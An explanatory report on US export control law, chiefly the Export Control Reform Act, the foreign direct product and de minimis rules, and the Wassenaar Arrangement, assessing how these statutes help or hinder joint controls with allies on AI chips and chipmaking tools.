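# US export control law beyond the Export Control Reform Act: which statutes would help or hinder a multilateral regime

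## How export controls work and why they need allies

Export controls are government restrictions on sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. States apply them mainly to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. But the United States controls only part of the supply. Dutch and Japanese firms build machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and Taiwanese and South Korean factories make much of the world's advanced logic and memory chips. So a statute that restricts American exporters effectively can still fail if it makes allied governments less willing to restrict their own.

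### Licenses, lists and laws

An export license is a government's permission for a particular shipment or transfer. The exporter describes the item, the buyer and the intended use, and an agency approves the application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items, the State Department licenses munitions and the Treasury administers sanctions, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). BIS's authority also covers reexports, which go from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one country.

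Some applications face a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS will refuse them unless the applicant shows good reason to approve. BIS approves some others on negotiated terms. In August 2025 it approved sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the trade economist Rogowsky in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (2026).

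An export can need a license because of the item, the buyer or the purpose. A list-based control describes the item in technical terms. The American entry for AI chips is numbered 3A090, and BIS simplified its wording in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the European Union's newest entries, in force since 20 November 2026, a chip needs a license if its "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, reaches 6,000, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. A data-center chip between 1,600 and 6,000 also needs one if its performance density is at least 5.92, where density is the performance score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. For example, a hypothetical data-center chip that scores 2,400 would need a license if that area were 400 square millimetres,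 a density of 6.0, but not if it were 500, a density of 4.8. The great advantage of a list like this is that any country can copy it, but companies can design chips to fall just below its thresholds. Rogowsky notes that Nvidia and AMD have both done this under the American rules with chips for China.

End-user controls apply to named buyers, such as the foreign parties on BIS's Entity List, who need licenses. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports when three Chinese firms were listed: the telecoms company Huawei (2019), the chipmaker SMIC (2020) and the memory maker YMTC (2022). The list can become outdated, however. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and because BIS did not list Honor, the controls on Huawei no longer applied to it.

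An end-use control depends on how the buyer will use an item. A tool that needs no license when shipped to a plant making simple chips can need one when shipped to a plant making advanced chips. Such a control covers items that no control list describes, but the exporter has to know what happens inside a customer's factory.

Allied export control law has relied heavily on lists. In SIA (2022), a comment to the US government, the American chip industry's trade association said that most partners required a license for items on an international list but generally not for unlisted items, unless there was reason to suspect diversion to military uses or weapons of mass destruction. An American control on a commercial Chinese chip plant therefore had no ready counterpart abroad, even where the allied government agreed with its aim.

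American controls also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Congress has delegated part of its constitutional power over foreign commerce to the executive branch by statute. The main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date. Under ECRA, BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and can change them without a vote in Congress. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch, and it needs authority from a statute or the Constitution. For instance, President Biden's Executive Order 14105 of August 2023 told the Treasury to restrict certain American investments in Chinese technology, and the Treasury then wrote the binding rules. An ally that adopts a restriction in exchange for an American one usually gets a regulation, which a later administration can undo.

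### One AI chip and the countries behind it

Most AI chips start as American designs. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts American firms' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96% in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67%, Google at 18% and Amazon at 11%. The software that engineers use to lay out the circuits is mostly American too. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the US share at 96%, based on data from about 2021. Washington can therefore do a good deal alone at the design stage.

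The design then goes to a factory, typically one that TSMC runs in Taiwan. Machines there repeatedly coat a silicon wafer with thin films (deposition), project the circuit pattern onto it (lithography), carve the pattern out (etching) and polish the surface flat. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used companies' 2024 revenues to work out who sells these machines.

| Chipmaking tool | Largest supplier | Other suppliers |
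|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79% | Japan 17% |
| Deposition | United States 61% | Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% |
| Dry etching | United States 59% | Japan 29%, China 11% |
| Polishing | United States 60% | China almost 11% (2023) |
| Advanced packaging | United States 65% | Japan 15%, China 7% |

ASML holds the Dutch share of the lithography market, and its position is stronger than that share suggests. TrendForce (2025) explains that chips finer than the 7-nanometer generation depend in practice on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and that only ASML can supply these machines for volume production. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first in the industry, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market. Japan also has choke points, which get less attention. Lin found that two Japanese firms made 96% of the tools that coat wafers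 with light-sensitive material before lithography.

South Korean firms lead in making the stacks of very fast memory that an AI processor needs beside it. A packaging plant, usually in Taiwan, joins the memory to the processor. The finished part goes into a server and then a data center, which may be in almost any country. A Chinese company can rent the data center's computing power over the internet without receiving a chip, a practice known as remote access.

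No country accounts for a majority of the value added in chipmaking tools, so US controls on them need allied support to be effective. The United States adds 41% of the value, Europe 24% and Japan 24%, according to the chip industry association's figures for 2024, which the American Action Forum reproduces. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips and tools for China without first reaching an agreement with its allies. It reached an informal understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, whose terms the three governments never published, and the Dutch announced their own restrictions that March. The allied controls did not fully match the American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026), American toolmakers may not maintain equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, so the American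 firms lose the business and the factories keep running.

In a September 2024 rule, BIS said that export controls are typically most effective when supplier countries adopt them together, and cited ECRA's statement of policy to that effect.

Every restriction gives Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese tools, a weakness of joint controls that adding allies will not fix. CSET found that China's share of the market for etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024, and its share for deposition tools rose from 2% to 7%. State funding also drove much of this growth, so the figures do not isolate the effect of controls, and market share lags behind technical skill. China gained almost no share in lithography, so the strongest control, which the Netherlands holds, is also the one losing its effect most slowly.

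### The four regimes and the limits of Wassenaar

Governments coordinate export controls through four informal groups, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes in a June 2026 backgrounder. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975 and covers nuclear material, equipment and technology. The Australia Group (1985) covers exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), which succeeded the Western Cold War committee CoCom, covers conventional arms and dual-use items, including advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

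None of the four regimes issues licenses. Members agree on lists and guidelines, and each applies them through national law. The lists also influence controls well beyond the membership. The EU bases its common dual-use law on them, and Taiwan, which is not a Wassenaar member, keeps similar controls.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor fit for a policy aimed at China. Its *Initial Elements* (1996) provide that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and leave each licensing decision to the member concerned. One member may approve a sale that another has refused, but for the more sensitive items it must notify the rest within 60 days. The arrangement's own decisions require consensus among its members, who now number 42 and include Russia.

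*Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that adding a new technology to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists can take up to three years. The plenary normally meets once a year. Russia has vetoed new entries since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The arrangement's text has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Members can still agree on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) highlights updated entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

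States have responded by working around the veto. A unilateral control is one that a single state adopts alone, such as the American rules of October 2022. A multilateral control comes from a broad standing regime such as Wassenaar. A plurilateral control falls between the two, with a small group of supplier countries agreeing on it. In September 2024 BIS introduced a license exception, which removes the need to apply for a license, for countries with equivalent controls on certain new technologies. CSIS counted eleven eligible countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for every technology. EU law ties the common list to international commitments, so the member states confirmed such commitments among themselves in May 2025, and the Commission added the blocked items as a separate "500 series". The chip thresholds of November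 2026 extend that series.

Analysts disagree about export controls that target particular countries. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) argued for a new regime, with a core of technologically advanced democracies, that would be free to address such countries. SIPRI worries that controls aimed at named states will erode the legitimacy of the old regimes, which still restrain the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also observes that Wassenaar remained useful despite the veto, because members discussed controls on chips and quantum computers there before adopting them at home. That is a fair defense of Wassenaar as a place for technical work, but quick agreement on controlling tools for Chinese factories seems hard to reach without a plurilateral arrangement.

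### Five questions for each law

Whether an American law helps or hinders a multilateral regime depends first on whether it gives the government new authority or only orders officials to use the authority they have. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export control authority to rented computing power. Much of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would instead require the executive branch to keep existing controls on chipmaking tools.

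The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own rules to their firms' products. Its supporters think allies have had long enough. But negotiators have less to offer if they cannot move the deadline or soften the terms, and an ally may wait to see whether the threat is real.

The 2024 license exception rewards partners that match US controls, but BIS created it by regulation and could withdraw it the same way.

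The law can affect whether allies believe American commitments. In May 2025 BIS began requiring licenses for sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. An ally that had shut its own companies out of a market because it trusted an American commitment would have reason to doubt later ones. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, sees a similar problem in the reported quarrels inside the Trump administration over selling Nvidia chips to China. A control set by statute would be harder to trade away but also harder to adjust for an ally's sake, so a gain in credibility can leave less room to bargain.

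US export control law could cost allied firms sales in China and expose them to Chinese retaliation. China bought $49.3 billion of the $135.1 billion in chipmaking tools sold worldwide in 2025, according to industry figures in Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026). Park argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset allies' uneven losses if cooperation is to last. On 30 November 2026, with the MATCH Act still before Congress, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to it at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, summarised POLITICO's reporting on the meeting in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing.

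## What the Export Control Reform Act permits and where it stops

ECRA gives the president enough power to carry out the American side of almost any joint control on goods. It is weaker on services, on the work of Americans at foreign companies, and on commitments to other governments. Congress passed it in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill, and its text begins at section 4801 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

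### From emergency orders to a permanent statute

ECRA's predecessors had expiry dates, and from the 1970s Congress repeatedly let them lapse. When the 1969 act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. When the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed, later presidents kept its controls going by invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the controls rested on IEEPA for nearly 24 years, from 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months when Congress revived the 1979 act.

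BIS kept issuing licenses through those years, but a standing part of trade law depended on a declared emergency. Congress also wanted tighter controls on China. Edward Royce, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill would close gaps that could let artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductor technology reach Beijing. Congress reformed the review of foreign investment at the same time.

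ECRA replaced the 1979 act but kept existing rules, orders and licenses in force until the government changed them (50 U.S.C. § 4826). In July 2022, in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit treated this as Congress endorsing the old regulations. The older parts of the EAR therefore have a stronger legal basis now than when the Commerce Department wrote them.

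Because the Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date, allies don't risk the American system lapsing in the middle of an agreement, though this does not protect any particular control. Congress also no longer faces deadlines that make it reopen the statute, so changes now have to be made through other legislation, as one was in the defense bill of December 2022.

### The policy on working with allies

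Section 4811 of the U.S. Code sets out ten policies for export controls, and several favor joint action. Controls "should be coordinated with the multilateral export control regimes". The section describes multilateral controls as "most effective" and unilateral controls on goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere as generally less effective. Section 4812 goes further and requires the president to seek the cooperation of other governments in imposing controls that match the American ones as far as possible.

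However, the president only has to seek cooperation, and there is no legal consequence if the effort fails. Neither section sets a deadline or requires the United States to wait for allies to adopt a control before imposing its own. Congress wrote that unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, but almost any control an administration would want to impose fits that description.

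Two less prominent phrases may do more for a joint regime. One purpose of the controls is to keep items from military programs that could threaten the United States "or its allies", so BIS can act against a danger that falls mainly on Japan or the Netherlands. Another is to carry out commitments under "international agreements and arrangements, including multilateral export control regimes". The word "including" leaves room for a deal among three or four supplier countries. BIS could adopt a control simply because the United States had promised it to a partner.

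Other parts of the policy could make allies suspicious. Section 4811 treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as a matter of national security, and it requires that American firms stay competitive in world markets. The Congressional Research Service notes that no earlier export control statute explicitly counted economic security as part of national security. A Dutch official could fairly ask whether a given control is meant to protect security or the business of an American toolmaker such as Applied Materials. But the policy also gives Washington a reason to want allied controls, since American toolmakers lose business to foreign competitors when a ban applies only to them.

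The last paragraph of section 4811 lets the government use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten policies. Read literally, this would require a control on etching tools to strengthen the defense industrial base, protect human rights and help NATO forces operate together. Few rules could pass that test, but BIS has little reason to worry about it because ECRA also bars most court review.

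### A wide power over goods

An "item" under ECRA is a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Section 4812 directs the president to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether the sender is American or foreign. ECRA's definitions do not set the limits of that jurisdiction, and BIS has used the foreign direct product rule to cover many foreign-made goods. Controls apply regardless of the form of the deal, so a company cannot escape them by moving technology into a joint venture instead of selling it.

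Section 4813 of the U.S. Code then gives the Secretary of Commerce sixteen tasks. Seven of them would matter most in a joint regime.

| Paragraph of 4813(a) | What Commerce does | Use in a joint regime |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Keeps a list of controlled items | Copies a list agreed with allies |
| (2) | Keeps a list of foreign persons and end uses that pose a threat | Names the same Chinese buyers as allies do |
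| (5) | Requires licenses, sets conditions, suspends or revokes them | Matches allied license terms |
| (6) | Runs a process to assess whether comparable foreign items are available | Finds the goods on which allied controls are missing |
| (14) | Creates exceptions to license requirements | Rewards countries with equivalent controls |
| (15) | Tells a person, by letter or regulation, that an export needs a license | Acts quickly on an ally's warning |
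| (16) | Takes any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit | Fills gaps between the other paragraphs |

Paragraph (6) reflects a concern Congress has had since 1969. If a Japanese firm sells a cleaning tool as good as the American one, and in sufficient quantity, the American control costs American firms sales and achieves little. Commerce must have a mechanism "to address that disparity", but Congress did not specify whether that means dropping the control or persuading Japan to adopt a similar one.

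BIS can reward a partner under paragraph (14) without asking Congress. It did something similar in July 2026, when it moved the United Arab Emirates into a country group generally reserved for close allies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, BIS cited the country's commitments to protect sensitive American technology. The change made several license exceptions available, though private Emirati companies still need BIS's approval to receive advanced computing items without a license.

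ECRA would permit far more control over goods than BIS has chosen to impose. In 2019, only 0.4% of American exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a license, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year. It approved about 85%, refused just over 1% and returned most of the rest without action. The refusals understate the effect of the controls, because companies do not apply for licenses they expect BIS to deny.

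### A narrow power over Americans

ECRA also lets the government control what American people and companies do, even when no controlled item is involved, but only for activities listed in section 4812. The list covers activities relating to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. In 2019 testimony that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, said that an American could not, for example, help a Chinese military intelligence agency operate a commercial satellite, even if nobody transferred controlled technology.

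A "United States person" for this purpose is a citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organized under American law, or anyone physically in the United States. The control therefore applies to an American engineer working for a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker, but not to a Dutch colleague doing the same job there. It does not directly cover a subsidiary that an American company sets up under foreign law. Congress could have included such subsidiaries, as it did in the definition for ECRA's anti-boycott provisions, which covers those that an American firm controls.

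In October 2022 BIS used this power to its limit by telling US persons that they needed a license to support the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China, because such support could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Section 4813 provides a possible legal basis for this requirement. Subsection (d) requires a license for activities that "may support" the production or use of the listed weapons, and subsection (e) lets Commerce announce by regulation that a given activity needs one.

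The phrase "may support" is loose. An engineer who services an etching machine may help a factory make chips, which may go into a supercomputer, which may be used to simulate a missile. But a similar chain would connect steel or electricity to weapons, and if such indirect links were enough, Congress would have had little reason to write a list.

The weapons theory also limits BIS's ability to grant licenses. Under subsection (f), Commerce must refuse an application if the activity would make a "material contribution" to one of the listed weapons. To let an American work at a South Korean company's plant in China, BIS would have to conclude that the work may support such weapons but would not contribute to them materially. That position is coherent but an awkward basis for licensing an ally's commercial factory.

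Congress widened the list in December 2022, when the defense bill for fiscal 2023 changed "foreign military intelligence services" to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". This added armed forces and police, but a commercial chip factory is neither. The amendment could be read as Congress accepting the October rule, or as Congress choosing not to add chipmaking when it had the chance. The stricter license requirement in section 4813(d) still names only the five weapons and nuclear categories, but it introduces them with the word "include", so the government could argue that others qualify.

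A new entry for advanced chipmaking would settle the argument. It would also give the control a legal basis that an ally could copy openly without agreeing that maintaining a memory-chip plant is a form of weapons proliferation.

### Section 1758 and the multilateral regimes

ECRA's most specific duty toward the regimes is in section 1758 (50 U.S.C. 4817), on "emerging and foundational technologies". Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies first identify technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. They must also take public comments.

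Commerce then has to impose "appropriate controls", and it can begin with an interim measure such as notifying a company by letter that it needs a license. At a minimum, it must require licenses for exports to countries under an American embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. Commerce need not require a license when an American firm buys manufacturing services abroad, as long as the foreign manufacturer gains no other rights to the technology. This exception would often cover a chip designer that sends its layouts to TSMC.

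Next, the Secretary of State must propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regimes. If a regime has not listed it after three years, the head of the responsible agency "may" decide whether national security justifies keeping the American control. Suppose the State Department proposed a new deposition technique to the Wassenaar Arrangement in January 2024 and Russia vetoed it. In January 2027 the agency head could review the control but would not have to, and the control would not expire without a review.

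When Congress wrote this test in 2018, a refusal at Wassenaar could indicate what US allies thought. Since 2022, a refusal may mean only that Russia objected. Section 1758 has no separate process for a small group of suppliers, but it does not define "multilateral export control regimes", so a new chip regime could probably qualify without an amendment.

BIS was slow to use section 1758. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, robotics and quantum technology. Industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow, while some members of Congress complained about the pace. By June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS had added 13 entries that it identified or described as emerging technologies. Eleven came from the 2018 and 2019 Wassenaar meetings, including software for designing the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography and technology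 for finishing wafers for 5-nanometer chips. Another, on biological cultivation chambers and precursor chemicals, followed Australia Group decisions. BIS acted alone on the remaining entry, which covers software that automates the analysis of geospatial images. In August 2020 BIS had also asked how to define foundational technologies, but none of the 13 entries came from that request.

In its first three years, the process mostly relabeled controls that the regimes had already agreed on. That is good evidence that regime lists and American law fit together well when consensus is possible. Because agreement usually came first, it is much weaker evidence on whether the duty to propose an item can win over reluctant allies.

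BIS can also avoid the duty by listing an item under its general power in section 4813 without first identifying it under section 1758. ECRA then does not specifically require the State Department to propose the item to any multilateral regime. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* points out that BIS always had authority to impose unilateral controls and had created a special series of list entries for them in 2012.

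### Fast rules and little court review

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules for comment and lets affected people challenge the final rules in court. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most government actions under ECRA from both provisions. The 1979 act had a similar exemption, but in section 4615 Congress also stated its intent that controls be proposed first, where practicable, with a meaningful chance to comment. Section 4821 has no such language and requires only that the president notify one Senate committee and one House committee of rule changes in advance and explain them.

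This speed suits joint controls, since BIS can publish a rule on the same day as the Dutch or Japanese government. BIS can also back away from a rule just as quickly. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the learned parameters) of the most capable AI models. On 13 May 2025 it announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later because BIS had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. A foreign government that relied on the published regulations would have misunderstood what the United States required in practice.

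ECRA's exemption from the APA does not free BIS from the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a special procedure for disapproving them. BIS argued that its press release was only a first step toward rescission, but GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted.

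Courts have allowed BIS more discretion. The leading case involved Changji Esquel, which operated a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List for using forced labor, which the company denied. The company argued that ECRA allows listings only for the purposes that section 4813(a)(2) refers to, such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and threatening military programs. Human rights appear in a different paragraph of ECRA's policy statement. The company's argument is reasonable if section 4813(a)(2) is read on its own.

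The company lost anyway. Because ECRA rules out ordinary APA review, the company had to show that the department had acted "ultra vires", that is, plainly beyond its powers. Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, held that the department must have violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". He compared the company's claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate attempt unlikely to succeed. Section 4813(a)(2) does not mention human rights, so it does not forbid listings on human rights grounds, and the catch-all power in paragraph (16) covers them. The court also owed the executive extra deference on foreign affairs.

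The ruling upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that the company was unlikely to win, but its reasoning applies well beyond textiles. Someone who challenged the October 2022 rule on chipmaking would have to find a clear prohibition in a list that omits chips. The government could reply that the policy statement calls for controls on "specific activities of United States persons" to preserve military superiority, and that paragraph (16) lets Commerce act on it. The challenger would have a better argument than Changji Esquel did, because section 4812 defines the power over people by listing the subjects it covers, but the case would still be hard to win.

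The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that the justices made no explicit exception for national security. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) sees a potential threat to the Entity List but expects courts to continue to uphold BIS's broad judgments. Moloney recommends that officials cite the specific part of ECRA that supports each listing and give the listed party a factual justification.

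Moloney's prediction is probably right, mainly because section 4821 exempts ECRA functions from section 706 of the APA. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that the ruling interprets section 706. Katsas had also described ultra vires review as even more favorable to the government than Chevron was, so BIS did not need Chevron in such cases. *Loper Bright* could matter more in a prosecution, where a defendant can dispute the meaning of ECRA without suing under the APA.

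Companies have had more success with other laws. In October 2025 a federal judge ruled in a freedom of information case that BIS had not justified withholding records about its listing of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, WorldECR (2025) reported. The ruling left the listing in place. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a decision upholding the drone maker DJI's place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which does not rest on ECRA. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the trial judge had upheld the listing without reading the classified evidence. In Changji Esquel's case, the D.C. Circuit had refused to weigh the evidence at all.

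This should reassure allies that US courts are unlikely to strike down controls the United States adopts under an agreement with them. But the courts are also unlikely to enforce section 4811's preference for multilateral controls, or to stop BIS from dropping a control that an ally has matched.

### Testing ECRA against a joint control

If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to stop selling certain etching tools to 20 Chinese factories, BIS could put the tools on its control list, name the factories, adopt the agreed license terms and exempt exports to the two partners. It would notify the two committees and publish the rule. For goods, ECRA already provides the American authority needed for these steps, so a bill that only restated this authority would add little.

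But ECRA does not fix how long the American control would last, since a later secretary could withdraw it. Section 4813 also does not provide for compensating allied firms that lose sales. An administration would have to negotiate both points separately.

Even US authority over services is less certain. The definition of "item" omits them, but section 4825, on coordinating export controls with sanctions, refers to "commodities, software, technology, and services", which suggests that Congress left them out of the definition deliberately. BIS has nevertheless acted in at least one area. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a rule of 16 November that covers certain foreign data center activities involving remote access. The House-passed bill on the same subject does not prove that BIS lacked the power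 to issue the rule. Katsas rejected a similar argument about a pending human rights amendment, reasoning that Congress may legislate simply to settle a dispute.

The government also generally cannot use ECRA to stop exports of certain informational materials, because section 4813(b) carries over exemptions from IEEPA, including one for those materials. A joint regime would need its members to compare license applications, which raises the separate question of how much confidential company data Commerce may show to a foreign government.

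## Controls on foreign-made goods and exemptions for allies

BIS uses two rules in the EAR to control some machines that foreign firms build abroad and that never enter the United States. Since 2022, it has often exempted countries that adopt similar controls. An allied government can therefore license its firms' sales to China itself or leave that to the US government.

### When a foreign-made machine comes under US law

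BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything inside the United States and to American-made items anywhere in the world. A foreign-made product also comes under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content (the de minimis rule), or if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment (the foreign direct product rule, or FDPR). Whether such a product needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

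The FDPR test has three parts. First, the product must be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chips from a Taiwanese factory that etches wafers with American machines can meet this condition even if they contain no American parts. Second, the product must be one of the goods the rule covers. Third, it must be going to a covered country, buyer or use, and many versions of the rule apply only if the seller knows this.

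BIS has written about ten versions of the rule. Five of them show how much the coverage varies.

| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| National security (1959) | Goods on the control list for national security reasons | China, Russia and other listed countries |
| Huawei (2020) | Any goods | Deals involving Huawei and other specially marked companies |
| Russia and Belarus (2022) | Any goods on the control list, and some others | Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea |
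| Supercomputers (2022) | Any goods | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking tools (2024) | Listed tools | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China |

Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, identifies the Huawei version as the first to target a particular company and to cover less sensitive goods. According to *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, Seagate, an Irish-incorporated disk-drive maker, used machines in Singapore to coat the surfaces of hard drives. The machines were direct products of controlled American technology, so Seagate needed a license to sell the drives to Huawei, even though the machines had reached Singapore lawfully and the drives were on no control list.

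The de minimis rule depends on value instead. The exporter calculates the market value of the controlled American content as a percentage of the finished product's market price. American parts count only if they would need a license when shipped alone to the same country. A part that would need a license only because the buyer is on the Entity List does not count, and neither does the technology that engineers used to design the product. For most destinations, including China, the product stays outside the EAR if the result is 25% or less. The limit is 10% for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

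Suppose a South Korean firm sells a deposition machine to a Chinese factory for $10 million. The machine contains $4 million of American parts, $3 million of which would need a license for China. The controlled share is therefore 30% of the price, so the machine comes under the EAR. If the firm replaces $500,000 of the controlled parts with Korean ones and keeps the same price, the share falls to 25% and the de minimis rule no longer brings the machine under the EAR.

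The threshold is zero for certain chipmaking tools that contain an American chip and are going to China. If the firm made such a tool and replaced every American part except one $20 chip, which is 0.0002% of the price, the tool would still come under the EAR. Replacing that chip would probably not help, because the FDPR for these tools also covers any that contain a chip from a plant with American-derived equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that this includes "effectively all chips on earth".

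American arms rules have a similar effect. Voetelink explains that a controlled defense part stays under US control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a larger system, however small a share of that system it makes up.

### Whether ECRA supports the rule

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) rests on the words "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" in 50 U.S.C. § 4812. The section also covers transfers by foreign persons, so Congress clearly expected controls to operate abroad, but it did not specify when a foreign-made item is subject to U.S. jurisdiction.

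*Out of Control* argues that ECRA covers only items that were already under American jurisdiction. The paper relies on the *Charming Betsy* canon, under which American courts prefer to read ambiguous statutes in ways that do not violate international law. The protective principle of international law lets a state regulate foreigners' conduct abroad when that conduct threatens the state's security. On this view, the United States may control a foreign-made weapon part going to a Chinese army unit, but probably not a robot vacuum cleaner going to a commercial electronics firm.

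The comment also questions whether security is the government's real motive. In late 2025 BIS extended its Entity List controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year as part of a trade deal over Chinese rare earths. Trading a security control for economic concessions makes the security justification harder to believe.

Voetelink applies the same protective principle and finds the rules lawful in principle, though he thinks Washington should justify its decisions better. The disagreement is largely about how direct the threat must be. He was also writing before the expansions of 2024 and 2025.

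The legal objection is weaker for chipmaking tools than for consumer goods, because a machine that can make advanced processors has a much clearer link to military power than a hard drive does. *Out of Control* criticizes all three Entity List versions of the FDPR for not limiting the type of product, but the newest, written for companies marked with "footnote 5", covers only chipmaking equipment.

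Congress has also endorsed the method at least once. The No Technology for Terror Act of April 2024 wrote an FDPR for Iran into statute, using BIS's definitions. BIS had already issued an Iranian version by regulation in February 2023. The better inference is that Congress knew what BIS was doing and accepted it, since the regulation came first and the act did not change the other versions. A challenger could still argue that Congress legislates expressly when it wants controls to extend this far. The 1959 version has further support because it was in force when ECRA preserved existing rules in 2018.

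Courts may never settle the question. A company that BIS penalizes can seek judicial review, but an allied government has almost nowhere to sue. *Out of Control* notes that the United States has withdrawn from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. An ally that objects has to negotiate or resist, as European governments did in 1982 when the US government tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

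### How BIS has used exemptions

BIS published its Russia and Belarus rules on 24 February 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. BIS exempted 32 countries that had committed to adopt substantially similar controls: the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Companies in those countries followed their own governments' controls for most of these exports.

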